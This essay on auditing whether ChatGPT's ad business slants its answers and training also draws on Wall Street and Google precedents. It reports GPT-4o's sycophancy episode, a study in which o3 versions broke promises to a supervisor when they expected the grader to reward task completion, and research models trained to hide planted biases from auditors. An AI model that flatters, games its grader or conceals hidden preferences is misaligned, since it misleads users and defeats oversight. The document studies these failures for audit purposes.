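Web searches could cause false alarms, because every ad needs a landing page and ChatGPT might find that page by itself. The auditor can ask search engines not to index the page, and can also create a second invented company with a similar page but no ads. If ChatGPT mentions both companies, it probably found them on the web.

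Tests with invented advertisers can find leaked text, but they are poorly suited to detecting favouritism towards real companies. An invented company like Quillmere has no reviews or sales that could lead a ranking system to promote it, and no account manager to request special treatment.

### Confirming which software is running

OpenAI might show an auditor different software from the software that answers users, or change it after the auditor leaves. Hardware attestation can help with both problems. When a server starts, its chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software does. The chip then signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer can vouch for.

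Apple uses this technique in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple records the fingerprint of each release in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The user's device encrypts its request so that only servers running software from that log can read it. Apple also publishes the software so outside researchers can examine it for flaws. Apple built the system to protect privacy, but an auditor who had reviewed a version of ChatGPT's software could use the same technique to confirm that OpenAI was still running it a month later.

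Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues extended the idea to tests of AI models in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The company's model and the auditor's tests both go into a protected area of a processor, so neither party has to show its material to the other. The hardware signs the results along with fingerprints of the model and the tests. A user could later check that a service was running the tested model. The researchers built a prototype with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, but running a service for 1.2 billion people would be a much larger task.

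Attestation covers only the software that the chip measures. If the protected area contained the model but not the programs that assemble its input, one of those programs could add a sponsor's name to the prompt without changing the fingerprint. OpenAI also updates ChatGPT often, and someone would have to review each new version before its fingerprint could serve as evidence.

The people who own a server can also attack it physically. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They extracted secret keys, including some that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with those keys could forge the attestation evidence. Apple has an outside observer monitor its inspection of new servers, and an auditor of OpenAI would probably need a similar arrangement.

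### Proving that the model's calculation is correct

A cryptographic proof can do part of the same job without relying on a chip. The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a value that hides the weights but prevents the company from changing them later. The company can then prove that those weights produced the output for a given input, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

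Such proofs take a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported producing one in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, which does the calculation itself in about a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. Proof methods have probably become more efficient since, but the leading models are also much larger. Proving every ChatGPT answer still looks impractical, although an auditor could demand proofs for a few answers picked at random after OpenAI had sent them. An auditor with supervised access to the weights could instead repeat the calculation, which would take less computation than a proof.

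Neither attestation nor a proof can show that an answer is commercially neutral. If the system prompt included an instruction to favor advertisers, the attestation would confirm that the approved model was running, and the proof would confirm that the model had processed the instruction correctly. An auditor still has to examine what the software does and what text it receives.

### Whether the answer comes before the ad

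OpenAI could design its ad system to make these checks easier. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which the model first writes an answer without ads. Advertisers then compete to place ready-made ads between its paragraphs. The final text keeps every original sentence in order and marks the ads.

The company could make this design auditable by recording a fingerprint of each answer before the auction starts. The auditor would later remove the marked ads and check whether the remaining text matches the fingerprint. A match would prove, without replays or large samples, that the winning ad hadn't changed the answer.

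Showing that the system selects ads after it writes an answer would not prove that advertising had no effect on the answer. Advertisers' bids and budgets are already in the database when the user asks the question, and a program could consult them before the answer is written. The inserted ads might also remain in the conversation and influence the next reply. An auditor would still need to check the model's input for bids, budgets and earlier ads.

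Other proposed designs let advertisers bid while the model is writing, so that their content appears in the next fragment or passage. These bids are meant to change the answer, so noninterference fails by design. The auditor could only measure how much the bids changed the answer, and would have to generate a version without bids for comparison, because the system never produces one.

Blending ads into answers might place them more naturally, but a design that keeps the two separate doesn't have to be slow. In simulations with 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible places for an ad, Xu and colleagues' auction took about 1.25 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

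ChatGPT's current design is much closer to one that separates ads from answers, since its ads appear below the answer and come from different models and code. However, the order of events can't prove that the two are separate. Some ads arrive too late to display, which suggests that ChatGPT selects them while it is still writing the answer. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduces a format in which the ad appears while the user waits for an image, so OpenAI chooses the ad before the image exists.

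The separation between answers and ads could become harder to maintain. Stellar Moments reports that Awan described a later stage of advertising in which ChatGPT would look for products and deals on its own, based on what it had learned about the user's tastes. If merchants paid for a place in those suggestions, the recommendation would itself be the ad, and the auditor would have no separate answer to protect.

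## Checking whether revenue shapes later training

To find a slant that training has given the model, an auditor has to examine how OpenAI made the model and compare it with models made differently. Outside tests and replayed requests cannot reveal such a slant.

### How revenue could enter without an advertiser asking

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT's models. In post-training, OpenAI trains the model on example answers written by people or existing models, and scores the model's own attempts using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. When a candidate model looks promising, OpenAI gives it to a small share of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their usage patterns.

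User ratings could carry commercial information even if nobody intended it. Suppose one user asks about mattresses, buys the one ChatGPT recommends and gives the answer a thumbs-up. ChatGPT tells another user that their old mattress is fine, and they close the app without rating the answer. A reward model trained on millions of such ratings might learn to score an answer higher when it recommends a purchase.

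A/B tests could introduce a slant even if the training data had none. Suppose OpenAI prepared five candidates for each release, and their rates of recommending Northbed, the invented mattress company, varied by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Suppose also that a candidate's revenue had a 0.3 correlation with its Northbed rate. The best of five random draws is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so always releasing the candidate with the highest revenue would raise the Northbed rate by about 0.35 points (0.3 × 1.16). OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If each update built on the one before, five such choices would add about 1.7 points.

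OpenAI also trains on users' conversations. Someone who bought a Northbed through an ad may come back to ask how to clean it, which would put more about Northbed in the training data than if the company had never advertised. Someone who presses "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad puts the advertiser's own wording into the conversation. A television campaign could also lead many users to ask about Northbed, so this effect isn't unique to ChatGPT's ads, but it would still make false the claim that answers are the same as if OpenAI sold no ads.

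Finally, a new model trained to imitate an older model's answers can inherit its preferences. Deleting every answer that names an advertiser might not prevent this. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to answer "Fanta" when asked for its favourite soft drink. They then trained a copy of the original model to match the teacher's word probabilities while continuing sequences of numbers. None of the training text was about drinks, but the copy named Fanta in half of its answers to questions about soft drinks. The copy started from the same weights as its teacher, as an update to an existing model often would. A model built from scratch may be less likely to inherit a preference this way.

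### The April 2025 sycophancy episode

A product signal has already changed ChatGPT in a way OpenAI didn't intend. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

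The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither explanation rests on a published experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

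OpenAI's checks did not stop it from launching the sycophantic model. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

Presumably nobody decided to make GPT-4o flatter people, so an investigator looking for such a decision would have found nothing. A commercial slant could also arise without anyone deciding on it, and it would be much harder to notice. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations within days, but no single conversation would reveal that ChatGPT now mentioned advertisers half a percentage point more often. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests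 look good. An auditor should ask whether its launch checks now include one for commercial slant.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Training can also teach a model to work out what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. They made two copies of each version. They trained one on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

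| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended largely on what it predicted would earn a reward. These versions came from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so a released model might behave better. The study tested honesty and coding style but not product recommendations.

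Still, the result suggests another way for a commercial slant to arise. Future models' training text will include public information about OpenAI's advertising business. A model that aims for high grades might then favour advertisers because it mistakenly expects the grader to reward sales. This is speculation, but an auditor could test it with the same method, by training one copy on documents saying that graders reward recommending advertisers and another on documents saying that graders penalise it. If the two copies recommended advertisers equally often, expectations about the grader would probably not be a problem.

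The researchers put these beliefs into training documents because models can recognise a test when the grader's preference appears in the prompt. In some of their examples, a model sided with users because it had concluded that the test rewarded doing so. An auditor who asked a model to choose between a user's interests and OpenAI's revenue might get an answer chosen for the same reason.

### What OpenAI says about ad data and training

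OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Its *What if I want to keep my history on* says this sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off by default for business customers. The statement doesn't mention Go, the other plan that carries ads.

OpenAI is vaguer about advertising data. It uses information on how ads perform to make them more relevant, and advertisers can send it records of what people buy. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows it to use advertisers' data to "measure and improve the effectiveness of our Services", and gives more relevant ads as an example. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reports similar wording in a policy dated 30 April 2026. ChatGPT is one of OpenAI's services, so the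 wording seems broad enough to cover training its models on purchase data, though it doesn't show that OpenAI does so.

OpenAI says that it keeps ad clicks out of ChatGPT's memory, but it doesn't say whether it can use them in training. The Model Spec's commitment on revenue should rule out using clicks as rewards. However, the commitment covers only what OpenAI intends, and training can go wrong without bad intentions, as it did in the sycophancy episode.

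A more useful promise would be: "We do not use ad views, clicks, revenue or advertisers' purchase data to train models, score their answers, filter their training data or choose between models." An auditor could check every part of it against records.

### Listing the data and the rewards

The audit should start with an inventory of every training run since the last model that predates ads. For each run, OpenAI would list the datasets, the filters it applied to them, and the reward signals and their weights. The inventory should also cover any older model that wrote or graded training examples, including that model's own data and rewards, because a preference can pass from one model to the next.

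The auditor then needs evidence that the people who wrote the list don't control. Computer logs can show which databases each training job read, much as records of press runs let the circulation auditors check publishers' claims. If a job read a table of ad clicks that isn't on the list, OpenAI would need to explain why.

A reward signal can act as a substitute for revenue even if its name doesn't suggest it. To test for this, the auditor can compare the rewards given to past answers that independent experts rated equally good. If answers that led to purchases through ads scored higher, the signal contains commercial information. This test requires combining conversations and sales records, which OpenAI should normally keep apart, so the auditor should run it on a separate system and delete the combined data afterwards.

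### Swapping brands in the reward model

The auditor can also test the reward model directly by taking an answer that recommends Northbed, replacing the name with that of a similar company that doesn't advertise, and scoring both versions. The question should state the same price, materials and return policy for both mattresses, so that neither answer deserves a higher score.

A small difference in score can matter a good deal. Post-training often balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the model is choosing between two answers that differ only in the brand, and training optimises that balance perfectly, then

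$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Here *p* is the original chance of recommending Northbed and *p′* is the chance after training. Δ is the difference between the two scores, and β is the strength of the penalty. If *p* is 24 per cent, Δ is 0.02 and β is 0.1, the chance rises to 27.8 per cent. Real training stops short of the perfect result, but a difference in scores that looks negligible can still add several percentage points to the chance.

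One favourable swap doesn't prove that advertising had any effect, because models favour some famous names even when the evidence is identical. The auditor should average the difference over many advertisers and similar non-advertisers, then repeat the test on a reward model trained before ads began. If the advertisers' advantage is much larger in the newer reward model, the auditor can look in the inventory for the cause.

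Swapping brands also can't detect whether training rewards answers that recommend buying something, regardless of brand. To test for this, the auditor should use cases where experts agree that the user doesn't need a mattress, and score pairs in which one answer recommends a mattress and the other explains why the user doesn't need one.

### Reading the launch records

Even if revenue doesn't influence the training data or rewards, OpenAI could still choose the candidate model that earns more. The auditor should read the A/B test results and launch reviews, including those for rejected candidates, to find out which figures the decision-makers saw and which ones affected their choice.

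The best evidence of whether revenue influences which model OpenAI releases would come from cases in which users or expert testers preferred one candidate model but another earned more. If OpenAI released the higher earner in nine out of ten such cases, revenue would be the obvious explanation. Finding that OpenAI usually released the higher earner across all cases would prove little, because people use a better model more and so see more ads.

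Revenue can also influence launches through a veto. A company might not favour models that earn more, but still refuse to release any model that cuts ad revenue by more than 1 per cent. That rule might block an update that makes the assistant tell users more often that they don't need to buy anything, but it would allow an update with the opposite effect. The auditor should look for limits on revenue losses as well as revenue targets.

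### Comparing two versions

The auditor can then measure whether the newer model treats advertisers differently. In this invented example, the auditor asks an older and a newer version the same questions, and counts how often they mention advertisers and a matched group of companies that don't advertise:

| | Older version | Newer version | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisers | 4.4% | 5.0% | +0.6 points |
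| Matched non-advertisers | 4.3% | 4.6% | +0.3 points |
| Difference | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

Both groups gained, perhaps because the newer version names more companies in general. That leaves 0.3 points to explain. The auditor should first rule out chance, which would take about 150,000 independent answers in each of the four groups. The auditor should also run both versions with the same system prompt and web search off, so that the difference has to come from the models.

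A real difference of 0.3 points still might not come from OpenAI's ad revenue. Companies that start advertising are often growing, and a newer model is trained on more recent web pages, where growing companies appear more often. Matching companies on last year's popularity won't remove this problem. The auditor can check for it by comparing two older model versions that OpenAI finished before it sold any ads. If companies that later advertised also gained 0.3 points between those versions, their growth is probably the explanation.

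A random holdout would provide much better evidence. Before training begins, the auditor randomly picks half of the advertisers to hold out. OpenAI removes everything connected with their ads from the training data and rewards, including clicks, purchases and conversations in which the ads appeared. The two halves should be alike in fame, quality and growth, apart from chance differences. If the advertisers whose ad data remained gain more mentions than the held-out ones, using that data almost certainly caused the difference.

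But this holdout could miss a general slant. If the model learned from Northbed's sales to recommend new mattresses more often, held-out mattress companies would benefit too. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train a second model from the same starting point without any commercial data. Training runs also differ by chance, so OpenAI would need several of each kind, probably with smaller models to limit the cost. And if both models learned from an older one that already had the slant, the comparison would miss what they had inherited.

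### How often auditors find planted preferences

These tests work best when the auditor knows what to look for. Researchers have also planted a behaviour in a model and measured how well auditors could identify it without being told what it was.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 test models with 14 hidden behaviours, including promoting themselves and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the test model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average across all the tools was 22.2 per cent. Tools that examined a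 model's internal calculations did worse overall than the best prompting tools, so access to the weights does not guarantee a better audit.

Talaei and colleagues, who planted the preference for Fanta, also developed a way to make it easier to find. They start with a trusted earlier version of the model and freeze its weights. Then they attach a very small trainable component, called a cartridge, and train it to make the frozen model imitate the suspect one on 5,000 unrelated prompts:

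$$\min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{suspect}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\alpha}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here α stands for the cartridge's settings, *x* is a prompt, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart the two models' word probabilities are. The cartridge is too small to copy every difference, so it copies the most consistent one. If that difference is a preference for Fanta, the frozen model starts mentioning Fanta even when nobody has asked about drinks.

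An AI auditor identified the preference in 33 per cent of its sessions with the suspect model and in all 30 sessions with the cartridge. On a second family of models, using the cartridge raised the rate from 8 to 47 per cent. The method requires the earlier version of the model and the suspect model's word probabilities. OpenAI could give these to an auditor, but ordinary users can't get them. The method also suits a single strong preference, and a slight slant towards thousands of advertisers might be too diffuse for the cartridge to capture.

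False alarms were common. In about a quarter of the sessions, the auditor reported that the model favoured nuclear energy, a preference nobody had planted. At that rate, an auditor who ran ten independent sessions and acted on any report would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Talaei and colleagues therefore looked at how often separate sessions identified the same preference.

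*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning. One model reads a few sample cases, such as loan applications, and suggests factors that might matter. The software then writes two versions of each case that differ only in one factor, and counts how often the decision changes. If the factor has no effect, the changes should go in both directions about equally often. In one test, Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 percentage points more often when the application used formal language, and almost never gave the tone as a reason.

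The more factors the software tests, the more will seem to matter by chance, so it requires stronger evidence for each. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs, a factor changes the decision to approval for 80 applicants and to rejection for 50. That difference would be statistically significant if the factor were the only one tested, but not if it were one of 50. To check the method, the researchers planted 40 secret biases through a model's instructions, and the software found 34 (85 per cent). But with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 4 to 5 percentage points. An auditor could give the software a list of advertisers to test, but it would need far more pairs to detect a slant of 0.3 percentage points.

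How researchers make their test models also affects the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, reported audits of 163 models, each with one of three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Auditors did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias, and they did better when the model mentioned the bias in its reasoning. Some training methods damaged the models' other abilities, and this damage was related to how much the auditing tools revealed, though not always in the same direction. Detection rates from such models may therefore be a poor predictor of detection rates for a polished commercial model.

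| Study | Planted behaviour | How often auditors found it | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours in 56 models | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Unknown, as every model had a planted behaviour |
| Talaei and colleagues | Preference for Fanta | 33% before distillation, 100% after; 8% and 47% on a second model | One false finding in about 25% of sessions |
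| Arcuschin and colleagues | 40 secret biases | 85% | Limited to 5% per search by design |
| Wang and colleagues | Three medical biases in 163 models | Varied by bias, scored from 1 to 5 | Unknown, as every model had a planted bias |

Most of these planted behaviours were far stronger than an accidental commercial slant would probably be. The Fanta model named Fanta in half of the relevant answers, and auditors working without the cartridge still usually missed it. When such an audit finds nothing, it is therefore weak evidence that a model has no commercial preference. A positive finding is more useful, because the auditor can test it with fresh questions and look for its source in the training records.

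### Proving which data trained a model

An inventory is reliable only if the records behind it are accurate, so researchers have looked for ways to prove which data produced a model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that the developer give a verifier its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier reruns a few stretches of training and checks that each one leads to the next saved copy. Models also tend to predict recent training examples unusually well for a while, so the verifier can test whether each copy does this for the data it was supposedly just trained on.

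The researchers tested this on small language models. Reruns rarely match exactly because of rounding differences, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. A developer might hide a small extra dataset within that tolerance. The memory test is also better at showing that the listed data was used than at showing that no other data was. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so the developer would also have to save those examples and the reward for each.

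Cryptographic proofs could let a verifier check training without rerunning any of it or seeing the data, but they are much less practical. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Methods may have improved since, but leading language models are many thousands of times larger and train for a great many steps. Hardware attestation could instead provide a signed record of the code and data that each training job loaded, if the auditor trusts the chips. No leading AI company is known to have proved the training history of a commercial model in any of these ways.

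Even a complete and proven list of the training data wouldn't reveal why OpenAI chose that data. Suppose the list shows that someone removed 40,000 conversations in which ChatGPT had talked users out of buying something. The person responsible may have thought the answers were preachy, or may have noticed that they cost the company sales. The remaining data would be identical in both cases, and so would the model. To learn the reason, the auditor would have to interview the people who wrote and approved the filter and read their messages from that time.

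## Separating commercial staff from the people who shape the model

A firewall is a set of organisational rules that stop commercial staff from directing or rewarding the people who shape the model. Without one, commercial goals could influence the people who filter training data, for example, through their managers, their bonuses and their sense of what the company wants. Newspapers tried to create this separation by giving journalists and advertising staff different bosses. An AI company would need more than different bosses, because its ads and answers appear in the same app and a single release can change both.

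A fairly complete firewall would have eight parts. Any of them can be official policy and still fail in practice, so an auditor needs evidence about each.

| Part | Rule | Evidence that it works | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting lines | Nobody responsible for ad revenue manages people who train, test or release models | Past and present organisation charts; staff accounts of who sets their priorities | Both sides report to an executive with a revenue target |
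| Pay and targets | Ad revenue plays no part in model staff's goals, bonuses or promotions | Bonus formulas, appraisal forms and written reasons for a sample of decisions | A target such as "more conversations" stands in for revenue |
| Budgets | Advertising staff have no say in the model teams' hiring or computing power | Budget requests, including those the company refused | Projects that might raise revenue get computing power sooner |
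| Revenue data | Model staff cannot see revenue by advertiser, topic or model version | Access permissions and records of who opened which figures | Someone shows the figures in a meeting |
| Launch metrics | People outside advertising choose the measures for a release and write them down in advance | Dated criteria, compared with the reasons given for the decision | The advertising team gets a veto over releases that cost money |
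| Contacts | Advertising staff send requests to model staff through a named person, who logs them | The log, checked against calendars and messages | The real conversation happens over lunch |
| Blocking officer | An officer outside both teams can stop a release, and only the board can dismiss that officer | Past objections and what happened to them | The officer hears about a problem the day before launch |
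| Staff channel | Staff can report pressure to someone outside their own management | Reports and their outcomes; interviews with people who have left | Staff expect retaliation and say nothing |

Before a launch, engineers need to know whether a new model breaks the ads, but not how much each candidate model earned. The company could let ad engineers check that ads load properly and withhold the revenue figures from everyone else until after the release decision. An auditor could then check when each person first opened those figures.

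Interviews work best when they are about a particular event. Almost anyone will say yes if an auditor asks whether the model team is independent. The auditor learns more by asking five people separately what the advertising team wanted from the last release, then comparing their answers with internal messages from that month.

Staff may have financial reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. An auditor should read the current exit agreements before treating a lack of complaints through a staff channel as evidence that the company is keeping its promise.

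### The 2003 settlement with Wall Street banks

American regulators have imposed a firewall much like this on investment banks. The banks earn fees by helping companies sell shares, and they also employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. In the late 1990s, a bank that criticised a company's shares risked losing that company's business, and many analysts' pay depended partly on the banking fees they helped to win. In April 2002, New York's attorney general published emails in which Merrill Lynch's internet analyst, Henry Blodget, called InfoSpace a "piece of junk" while the bank was giving the company its highest rating.

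A year later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators took action against ten firms. In its *Statement Regarding Global Settlement Related to Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003), the SEC accused them of failing to ensure that their research was independent of their banking interests. The firms and two star analysts, one of them Blodget, agreed to pay $894 million in penalties and repayment of profits. Two more banks settled in 2004.

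The SEC's *Addendum A* also required the settling banks to give research and investment banking separate reporting lines and separate premises. Bankers could not evaluate analysts, influence their pay or budgets, or help decide which companies they covered. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on measures of the quality and accuracy of their work. Managers had to set the pay criteria in writing beforehand and record the reasons for each decision, and a board committee reviewed the process every year. An order from the Alabama Securities Commission (2003) shows that state regulators used the same principles for pay.

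Bankers and analysts could discuss a possible deal only through research managers or with a lawyer or compliance officer present. If an analyst briefed ten or more of the bank's salespeople about a share offering, the bank had to log the conversation. Staff had to immediately report any attempt to influence research.

Each bank also had to hire an independent monitor acceptable to the regulators. The bank paid the monitor but could not dismiss them without the SEC's approval, or offer them other work until three years after the job ended. The bank had to adopt the monitor's recommendations or persuade the regulators that an alternative was better. These protections were good, but the monitoring was brief. In one version of the rules, the monitor began a single review in April 2005 and had to report by October. Three years later, the bank certified its own compliance. The monitor's report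 was confidential, so investors could not read it.

### Whether the analysts changed

Analysts' ratings did become less favourable. Barber, Lehavy and colleagues found in *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (2006) that "buy" ratings fell from 74 per cent of recommendations in mid-2000 to 42 per cent in June 2003, while "sell" ratings rose from 2 to 17 per cent. But share prices collapsed in those years, other industry-wide rules took effect in 2002, and the change came before a court approved the settlement in October 2003.

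A better test is to compare analysts whose banks did business with a company to analysts whose banks did not. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues did this in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009). After the reforms, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no more likely than others to rate it optimistically, but they were still reluctant to rate it pessimistically. Recommendations overall also became less informative to investors.

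In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (2017), Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller compared banks that had settled with banks that had not, to separate the effect of the settlement from that of the industry-wide rules. Favouritism towards banking clients fell substantially at the banks that had settled. It remained strong at the others, which also had to follow the industry-wide rules.

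This evidence suggests that a firewall can work when regulators back it, and that rules alone are less likely to. It doesn't show which part of the settlement worked, because the separation, the monitor, the fines and the public embarrassment all affected the same banks.

Several banks bound by the 2003 settlement, including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, were later fined for using their analysts to compete for business. In 2010 the retailer Toys "R" Us was planning to sell shares, and asked banks' analysts to present their views before it chose which banks to hire. FINRA, the industry's own regulator, found that ten firms had used their analysts to compete for the work and had offered favourable coverage. It fined them a total of $43.5 million in 2014. Bankers hardly needed to give the analysts orders, because the retailer had made it obvious what it wanted to hear.

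The banks tried for years to end the restrictions. According to Posner, the SEC opposed a complete termination in 2010 but accepted the removal of some provisions. The judge still refused to let bankers and analysts discuss deals without a chaperone. In December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the remaining requirements if the court approved, partly because FINRA had adopted its own rule on analysts' conflicts in 2015 (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). FINRA's rule may be better than the rules that failed at banks outside the settlement, but like them, it applies to the whole industry.

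### What Google meant by separation

Before Google sold any advertising, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, predicted in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they wrote that a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They added that a search engine could slightly raise the ranking of friendly companies, and that this would be very hard to detect.

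Google later funded itself with ads anyway. When it went public in 2004, its founders compared it to a well-run newspaper, where advertisers' payments do not influence the articles. On 20 April 2019, Google's search spokesman, Danny Sullivan, wrote that search was "completely separate from ads" and used no advertising signals to judge relevance, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2019).

Emails from the same months, which the US government obtained for an antitrust case, show that the people running the two businesses were less separate. On 5 February 2019, Jerry Dischler of the ads team declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, because search revenue was falling short. He asked the search and Chrome browser teams to help find out why people were searching less than forecast. Darin Fisher, an engineering leader at Chrome, forwarded the message to Ben Gomes, the head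 of search. Dischler had asked recipients to keep it within a small group, partly because "we also pride ourselves in not asking our teams to worry about revenue".

Some search executives were already unhappy. Finance staff wanted them to promise more daily users, and Google's draft goals for 2019 included a 2 per cent rise in commercial searches. Shashi Thakur, who led much of search engineering, objected that helping people finish a task efficiently might reduce the number of searches. "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads," he wrote. Gomes replied on 6 February that search was "getting too close to the money". He thought his team could help investigate a loss of queries but not "help with revenue loss".

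The thread also shows why an auditor should not rely on official targets. A colleague asked to remove the growth figure from the company's published goals, in case it leaked and raised investors' expectations. Thakur then suggested that the search team keep the full version as its goal with the ads team. An auditor who read only the published goals would have missed the growth figure.

In March, Gomes drafted an email to Prabhakar Raghavan, then in charge of ads. He wrote that Google could easily increase searches in ways that were bad for users, and that judging launches by the number of searches would have a "subtly bad effect" even if the company decided against doing so. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Gomes later testified that he would never have considered those methods, such as turning off spelling correction.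 He said he had written the email while annoyed and did not believe he had sent it.

The two sides eventually agreed on a different measure that grouped related searches together. Someone who searched for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" would count as having one need, so Google would get no credit for making that person search again. An AI company could similarly count the problems its assistant solves, though it would have to prevent the assistant from inventing problems to solve.

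The pressure continued on 3 May, less than two weeks after Sullivan's statement, when Dischler asked Chrome's managers to reconsider whether to undo a design change because the ads team was short of its revenue plan. Chrome's Anil Sabharwal had written that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users. Dischler also reported that the search team was helping to speed up a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". He asked about "ranking tweaks" too, but these seem to have concerned suggestions in Chrome's address bar, not the order of web results. Slides that the U.S. Department of Justice put into evidence included a recommendation that search and ads staff work together earlier on features such as job listings.

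### Google's reply and the court's findings

None of these emails shows that an advertiser bought a better position in the organic results. When a government lawyer asked Gomes whether Google tried to keep the search and ad businesses separate, he answered "No". He said the division meant that a company's spending on ads could not affect its ranking. The two teams, he said, were still making one product, had to agree on how the page looked, and wanted to keep users for the long run. Google has since repeated that its ad systems do not affect organic results. Ed Zitron, a critic of the company, quotes that reply in *In Response To Google* (Where's Your Ed At) and calls it semantics, because the emails show search executives under pressure from advertising and finance.

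Both can be right, because Google was defending the claim that buying ads does not earn a company better treatment, while the emails are about the broader claim that selling ads does not change the product. An auditor who did not ask what "separate" covered would have confused the two claims.

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text ads, largely through deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. He also found that Google had concluded in a 2020 study that it could make search significantly worse without losing search revenue. This suggests that a dominant company may have less reason to fear losing customers, which companies often say is why they would never slant their product. The case was not about whether advertisers could buy organic rankings, and Mehta did not find that they could.

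In 2020 Raghavan took over search from Gomes while remaining responsible for ads, so the two businesses then reported to the same executive one level lower in the company than before. The public learned about the emails only in 2023, when the government used them in a lawsuit about a different issue.

### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI has described how its ad software is separate from its chat model, but its five advertising principles do not mention reporting lines, pay or an officer who could block a release. When it published them in January 2026, Fidji Simo was chief executive of applications and so oversaw both the ChatGPT product and the business of making money from it. Asad Awan led advertising. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki led research and reported to Sam Altman, not to Simo. The researchers therefore had some distance from the advertising business, but the staff who decided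 how ChatGPT should work had the same boss as the advertising staff. An auditor would need to know who had the final say over releases and whether these reporting lines have changed since.

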